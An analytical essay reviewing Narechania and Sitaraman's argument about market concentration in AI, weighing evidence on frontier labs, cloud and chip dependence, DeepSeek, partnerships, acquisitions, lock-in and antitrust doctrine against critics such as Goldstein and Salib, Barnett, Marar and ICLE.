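Narechania and Sitaraman predicted that the biggest technology companies would "retain control over a significant share" of the model layer. They were thinking particularly of Google, but also of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI.

The prediction is only partly right about ownership. Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier in 2026. Of these, only Google DeepMind belongs to one of the old technology giants. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model in Raschka's comparison on December 3, 2026. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the leading closed models, and Microsoft's position still depended largely on a company it did not own outright.

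The prediction looks more accurate if investment and supply count as control. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, mapped the relationships among 25 companies in the AI supply chain. He found that AI laboratories and cloud providers mostly formed partnerships, and tentatively concluded that this was largely because the laboratories needed computing power. Microsoft built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google, so Google was an investor and supplier as well as one of its main competitors.

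Goldstein and Salib reply that no big technology company owns OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. This is a fair objection to the word "control." A company with several backers can also play them off against one another. In February 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from investors that included Amazon and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft but no less dependent on large chip and cloud companies as a group. "Dependence" therefore describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than "control" does, and that dependence still supports the paper's concern about the lower layers.

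### DeepSeek and the claim of stability

DeepSeek became the best-known challenge to Narechania and Sitaraman's claim that the industry is stable enough to regulate now. In late 2024, the company released V3, a free model that outperformed GPT-4. DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train it, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4.

The $5 million doesn't include the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI has research costs too, and that other companies can now copy DeepSeek's methods. They see V3 as an example of "fast following," in which a company matches the leaders a few months later for much less money.

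How much less depends on how far behind the follower is. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a model six months later would still cost 59% as much:

0.5^(6/8) ≈ 0.59

That is still expensive if the original cost $1 billion. Followers can save much more by accepting a slightly weaker model, since the last improvements in performance take a disproportionate amount of computing power. Catching up with an old model gets cheaper, but the leaders keep spending more to build the best new one. Goldstein and Salib cite another estimate that the computing cost of the largest models doubles every eight months.

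Sitaraman responded to DeepSeek in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 post on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of legal scholars. He acknowledged that a small firm had matched or beaten American companies "with a fraction of the resources." He called the model layer "more competitive" than chips and cloud computing, but added that even its newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts." He named OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and France's Mistral, but not DeepSeek, the firm that fits this description least well.

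His reply works better for the lower layers, where DeepSeek changed little. The frontier has also been more stable than the constant releases suggest. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers in 2023, and all three still lead in 2026. The companies just behind them have changed much more. Meta's Llama was the obvious open-weight model in 2023, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since overtaken it. A regulator who had designed rules for cloud providers in 2023 would still recognize that market, but any assumption that only rich American companies could make a competitive model would have proved wrong within two years.

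### Rivalry is not the same as easy entry

Much of the evidence against the paper concerns how hard existing companies compete, and on this point it is strong. The lead has passed among several laboratories, and prices have fallen quickly. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Customers benefit from this competition even if no new company enters the market.

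How easily a company can enter the market depends on where it wants to compete. Newcomers are common behind the frontier. Interconnects describes the open-model field as far more crowded than the market for closed models, which has four substantial providers. Open models are much cheaper once they can do a task, but the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and customers who need those tasks still have few companies to choose from.

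Goldstein and Salib present OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that new companies can reach the frontier, since both overtook Google despite its money and its head start in research. But both companies started when the frontier was much cheaper to reach. A GPT-3 training run reportedly cost $10 million to $12 million in 2020, roughly a hundredth of the $1 billion that some people have suggested for GPT-5. xAI, the most plausible example of a company that reached the frontier later, was backed by one of the world's richest people.

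## The harms the paper expects, and what its opponents answer

AI companies compete hard today, but Narechania and Sitaraman worry about what dominant companies can do to the customers and rivals who depend on them. They describe five kinds of economic harm. AI had spread too recently to supply many examples, so they expect abuses to follow "familiar and recognizable pathways" from older industries such as railroads and operating systems. Their evidence is therefore uneven:

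| Harm | Already reported | Inferred from other industries | Predicted for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | High cloud margins, TSMC's priority for Apple | Monopoly prices, refusals to sell | Costlier access to models, flaws that spread to many applications |
| Self-preferencing | Microsoft's threat to cut off search rivals | Favoritism by internet providers and by Windows | Better terms for a model developer's own applications |
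| Copying | Complaints about Amazon's cloud | Investors avoiding start-ups that a platform could crush | Model developers copying their customers |
| Acquisitions | No AI example | Platforms buying potential rivals | The same in AI |
| Lock-in | Exit fees, incompatible clouds | | |

### Price and quality

The best evidence on price comes from cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a 2021 analysis by Andreessen Horowitz for the claim that providers like Amazon can earn margins of about 30%. The firm also estimated that fifty large software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own servers. A much smaller yearly saving could produce that gain. If investors pay $25 for each dollar of yearly profit, for example, a combined saving of $4 billion a year is enough.

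Andreessen Horowitz describes a paradox in which start-ups have to rent servers, and switching costs keep them renting even once they are large enough to run their own more cheaply.

Neither number proves that cloud providers overcharge, since a margin of 30% may be a fair return on very expensive buildings and equipment. Marar (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* that the cloud lowers barriers to entry because AI developers can start without data centers of their own. The paper is a primer for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. The cloud does lower barriers in this way, but renting it can be much cheaper than building a data center and still cost more than it would with more competition.

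The evidence on chips is thinner. During a shortage in 2021, TSMC gave Apple priority over buyers of PC and networking chips. Apple had also reportedly "locked up" all of TSMC's capacity for 5-nanometer chips. Narechania and Sitaraman call these the most advanced chips at present, but their source is from 2020, and by February 2024 Marar was reporting plans for 2-nanometer chips that year. When a supplier cannot fill every order, putting its largest customer first is ordinary business. The episode shows how much other companies depend on TSMC's choices, but it does not show abuse. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that ASML has not obviously exploited its monopoly, and Marar agrees.

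Higher prices for models are still only a prediction, and so far prices have fallen. The paper's point about quality doesn't depend on price. If one or two models serve a whole type of use, such as text or images, every application built on them inherits their flaws.

### Self-preferencing and partnerships

A company that supplies its own competitors can charge them extra or even stop supplying them. In March 2023, Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that license Bing data, after some of them used it for their own AI tools. This is the paper's clearest observed case, though many companies would object to a rival training on their data. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite a 2023 report that Nvidia preferred not to allocate many chips to companies trying to compete with it.

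Other forms would be harder to notice. In Narechania and Sitaraman's hypothetical example, someone asks Bing what to do at the weekend and it suggests playing Call of Duty, a video game that Microsoft owns. They also ask whether a new word processor could compete with Microsoft Office without a built-in AI assistant. If customers come to expect one, a newcomer has to enter two markets at once.

Barnett (2026) answers this last argument directly in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, cites Narechania and Sitaraman in a footnote as an example of the objection that Microsoft gains an advantage by building OpenAI's technology into its products. The footnote points to their description of the model layer, not their section on self-preferencing. Most of his article addresses competition agencies,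 so only part of it replies to Narechania and Sitaraman.

He answers that US antitrust law protects competition rather than individual competitors. Customers benefit if Office becomes more useful, and other companies can assemble similar packages. Amazon offers Anthropic's models through its cloud, and Oracle made a deal to offer Google's. OpenAI has even sold its own products for less than Microsoft charged for its versions of the same technology.

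Barnett accepts that integration can harm competition when it keeps out rivals who are at least as efficient. His example is the US government's case against Microsoft over Netscape, an early web browser. Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows and used restrictive contracts to block Netscape's main routes to customers. On this view, the harm depends on whether rivals can get what they need from someone else.

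For AI developers, he thinks they can. He describes the partnerships between large technology companies and model developers as an efficient division of labor. Microsoft, for example, supplied money and computing power, and OpenAI supplied expertise. Without such a partner, OpenAI might have remained a little-known start-up. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It exchanged that position for a right of first refusal in January 2025 and gave up that right in October. By then OpenAI had also signed cloud deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave.

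The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center skeptical of antitrust intervention, made a similar case to the US Justice Department in 2024. It pointed out that Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic when the company was worth $18.4 billion. The investment equaled about 22% of that value, and Amazon reportedly got no board seat. ICLE argued that blocking such deals could protect OpenAI by depriving its challengers of money. ICLE did not name the paper in its comments, but it cited in a footnote an opinion piece that Narechania and Sitaraman wrote for Politico in January 2024.

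The end of Microsoft's exclusivity is strong evidence against the fear that one company could lock up the leading model developer, though OpenAI still depends on large cloud companies as a group. Barnett also argues that ordinary venture capital may be unable to finance a leading model, which makes a large partner nearly indispensable. He sees these partnerships as a way for start-ups to enter the market. Narechania and Sitaraman start from much the same fact but are concerned that every start-up needs the help of a few companies.

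US officials took the second view seriously. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for the developers to switch providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The report was a study and made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Barnett, whose information runs to the end of 2025, describes investigations of such partnerships as stalled at an early stage or possibly still open.

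### Copying, acquisitions and lock-in

Several companies have complained that Amazon's cloud business copied their products and sold its own versions. Besides MongoDB, the paper cites Elastic, a search software company whose shares fell in March 2019 after Amazon announced a competing open-source project. Narechania and Sitaraman expect model developers to copy applications in the same way, since a developer can see which of its customers' ideas succeed and add them to its own product.

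Narechania and Sitaraman are even more concerned about companies that never start. Investors may refuse to fund a business if the dominant platform is likely to crush it, and venture capitalists call such markets a "kill zone." The paper supports this with an economic model by Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, which it cites when discussing copying, although the model is mainly about acquisitions. In the model, customers who expect a platform to buy a new product wait for the purchase instead of switching. The start-up therefore attracts fewer users, so the platform can buy it for less and investors have less reason to fund it.

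A model of this kind shows only that a kill zone is possible. The investment figures Barnett collected suggest that any such effect in AI is weak. By August 2025, investors had put an estimated $98.7 billion into independent developers of general models and $6.2 billion into AI coding start-ups. The coding start-ups compete directly with products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so a kill zone should have kept investors away from them. The totals do not show which companies investors turned down, but they are hard to reconcile with a general fear of backing competitors to the giants.

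The paper's two-sentence section on acquisitions argues that dominant companies buy potential challengers before they become dangerous, but it gives no example from AI. Elsewhere, the paper adds that an early sale deprives investors of the larger gains they could make if the company stayed independent. By contrast, ICLE concludes that people start more companies when they can hope to sell them.

Marar cites a 2020 survey of 175 companies that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft acquired between 2015 and 2017. It found only one possible "killer acquisition," in which the buyer shuts down a competing product. In most cases, the buyer absorbed the technology and staff. This is a good answer to the charge of killer acquisitions, but the paper's charge is broader, since buying a challenger ends its competition with the buyer even if its product survives.

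A version of this problem has since appeared in AI. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid more than $600 million to license its technology. Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that August, for an estimated $2.5 billion. Such deals can give a large company most of what it wants without formally buying the start-up. Barnett considers the regulators' concern appropriate but thinks both start-ups may simply have needed more money than they could raise. None of the investigations into Inflection went forward. The US Justice Department was investigating the Character.AI deal in May 2025.

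Lock-in is the best supported of the five harms, since the British cloud investigation also found barriers to switching. The paper also lists multi-year contracts as an obstacle. OpenAI's new cloud deals show that a very large customer can overcome these barriers, but a hospital or shop with its records in one cloud has much less bargaining power and fewer engineers to manage the move.

### Fragile supply chains

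Narechania and Sitaraman expect concentration to harm people who never buy an AI product. Weapons and hospitals use the same advanced chips as chatbots, and if one company makes nearly all of those chips, an epidemic, a storm or a war can interrupt the supply for everyone. TSMC's location in Taiwan adds to the risk, because China might try to take the island by force.

This argument combines the risk of relying on one manufacturer with the risk of relying on one location. Three competing manufacturers in Taiwan would be just as exposed to a war as one, while a single manufacturer with factories on several continents would be much less exposed. More competition reduces the military risk only if some of the competitors build outside Taiwan, and the paper does call for a more geographically diverse supply chain.

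Cloud computing has similar weak points. A cyberattack, bad weather or one employee's mistake could disable many applications at once, and customers could not quickly restart them with another provider because providers' systems differ. The US Treasury warned in 2023 that an incident at one provider could affect many banks at the same time.

Amazon's outage on October 20, 2025, was close to what Narechania and Sitaraman had described. A software fault at its data centers in Virginia took many websites and apps offline for hours, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Small providers have outages too, and may well have more of them, but these happen at different times, so a bank's website and its customers' other means of payment are less likely to go down together.

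For models, the danger is an error that nobody notices. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a pandemic in which only one company has a model that can diagnose patients, and the model gives plausible but wrong answers. Doctors everywhere would make the same mistake, with no second model to check against. The paper describes a similar risk for armed forces that rely on a single model. It gives no real example of such a failure, which is less likely today than it seemed in 2023 because many general models now compete. The risk remains plausible in specialized fields, where few companies have the necessary data.

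### Inequality and political power

Narechania and Sitaraman expect inequality both within and between countries. Within a country, a few companies would collect most of the profits, which would go mainly to executives, shareholders and highly paid engineers. Between countries, companies in a few rich economies would profit from data collected everywhere else. They also argue that systems built mainly around English could speed up the loss of endangered languages.

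Both outcomes are plausible, but the paper does not estimate how much of either would come from concentration. If ten American companies shared the profits instead of three, their shareholders would still be richer than most people, and most of the money would still go to the United States. Competition would help mainly by lowering prices, which would leave customers with more of the gains.

Narechania and Sitaraman see two dangers for democracy. The first is that if people get much of their information through a few models, the companies behind them can influence which subjects the models raise and how they present them. A company might do this for profit, or its owner might do it for ideological reasons. The second is that wealth brings political influence. Large companies lobby on taxes and labor law as well as on their own industry. The paper also cites research finding that when rich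 Americans disagree with the majority, the majority's preferences have almost no effect on policy. Other political scientists dispute that result, partly because the rich and the majority agree on most issues. None of this evidence is specific to AI, so the political harms are inferences from other industries.

Marar objects to the use of antitrust law for such purposes. Courts can estimate whether a merger will raise prices, but they have no common measure for weighing prices against democracy or workers' rights, so adding these aims would make their decisions arbitrary. Separate laws could pursue those aims better. Marar directs this criticism at the "neo-Brandeisians," a movement for stricter antitrust named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. This criticism applies only partly to Narechania and Sitaraman, because most of the remedies they propose are separate laws.

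### Can competition reduce bias?

The paper's most surprising claim, which builds on Narechania's earlier work, is that a lack of competition is partly responsible for biased or intrusive AI. Narechania and Sitaraman give the example of cancer-detection software whose maker controls the only good data, so hospitals that dislike its errors have no alternative. On privacy, the paper cites an unpublished study by Yifei Wang, which found that competition led to better protection.

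Narechania and Sitaraman "do not mean to suggest" that competition or regulation is sure to cure bias. They want changes in market structure to accompany rules against discrimination, not to replace them.

Their own second example shows that the caution is justified. They imagine a biased facial recognition system that police keep using because its maker has driven out the competition. But the customers are the police, not the people the system wrongly identifies. If police departments care more about price or speed than about bias, ten competing suppliers could all sell biased systems. Competition works better in the cancer example, because hospitals have strong reasons to want correct diagnoses. Marar traces bias to unrepresentative or badly labeled data and to flawed design, all of which can occur in a competitive market.

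### Why the authors do not rely on lawsuits

Narechania and Sitaraman base their doubts about antitrust suits on three Supreme Court decisions. One of them, *Brooke Group* (1993), set the recovery-of-losses test for predatory pricing, or selling below cost to drive out a rival. In AI, a cloud provider could cut its prices until a newcomer gave up, and a court might not be convinced that the pricing was predatory until after the newcomer had left the market.

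Some lower courts had required a monopolist to share an "essential facility" if competitors could not reasonably build their own and sharing was feasible. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected this doctrine, but it warned that forced sharing could discourage investment. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that clouds and foundation models might qualify as essential facilities. Even a sympathetic court might hesitate to apply the doctrine to clouds, because it requires a monopolist and the paper itself describes three large providers.

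Suppose a company charges rival internet providers $40 a month to use its lines and sells its own internet service to households for $35. A rival that matches the $35 price loses at least $5 a month on every customer. AT&T's rivals complained of such a price squeeze in *linkLine* (2009), and the Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at all. A model developer could squeeze the makers of applications in the same way.

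Private lawsuits are also risky for companies that depend on the defendant. An application maker might hesitate to sue the company that supplies its model.

Marar agrees that predatory-pricing and refusal-to-deal claims rarely succeed, but thinks the high standard is useful. Low prices are good for customers, and a court that punishes them by mistake raises prices for everyone. Forcing companies to share what they build gives them less reason to build it. Marar therefore wants courts to judge each practice by its effects in a particular market. ICLE adds that nobody yet knows the boundaries of AI markets. A translation program competes with human translators as well as with other programs, so its share of "AI translation" could overstate its market power.

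ICLE also warned against assuming that the established tech giants would win. In April 2023, ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had 19.5 million, even though Google had enormous amounts of data. ChatGPT still led in December 2025, when Barnett puts its share of the US chatbot market at about 75% and Google's at about 6%. But he notes that Google had caught up somewhat since building its newer chatbot, Gemini, into its search engine and office software. Narechania and Sitaraman expected integrated companies to have this kind of advantage.

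Both sides accept that regulators will make mistakes, but they disagree about which mistakes last. Marar and ICLE fear that a wrong intervention will keep products from being developed, and that nobody will know what was lost. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that by the time a court acts, customers will have settled on the dominant company and its rivals will have gone out of business.

The US case against Google's search engine partly supports each view. The Justice Department sued in 2020, but the court did not decide on remedies until September 2025. In the meantime, ChatGPT appeared and became Google's most serious challenger in years, without any help from the court. But the remedies also prohibited exclusive contracts for distributing Gemini, so a lawsuit about an older market produced a rule for AI before Google dominated chatbots.
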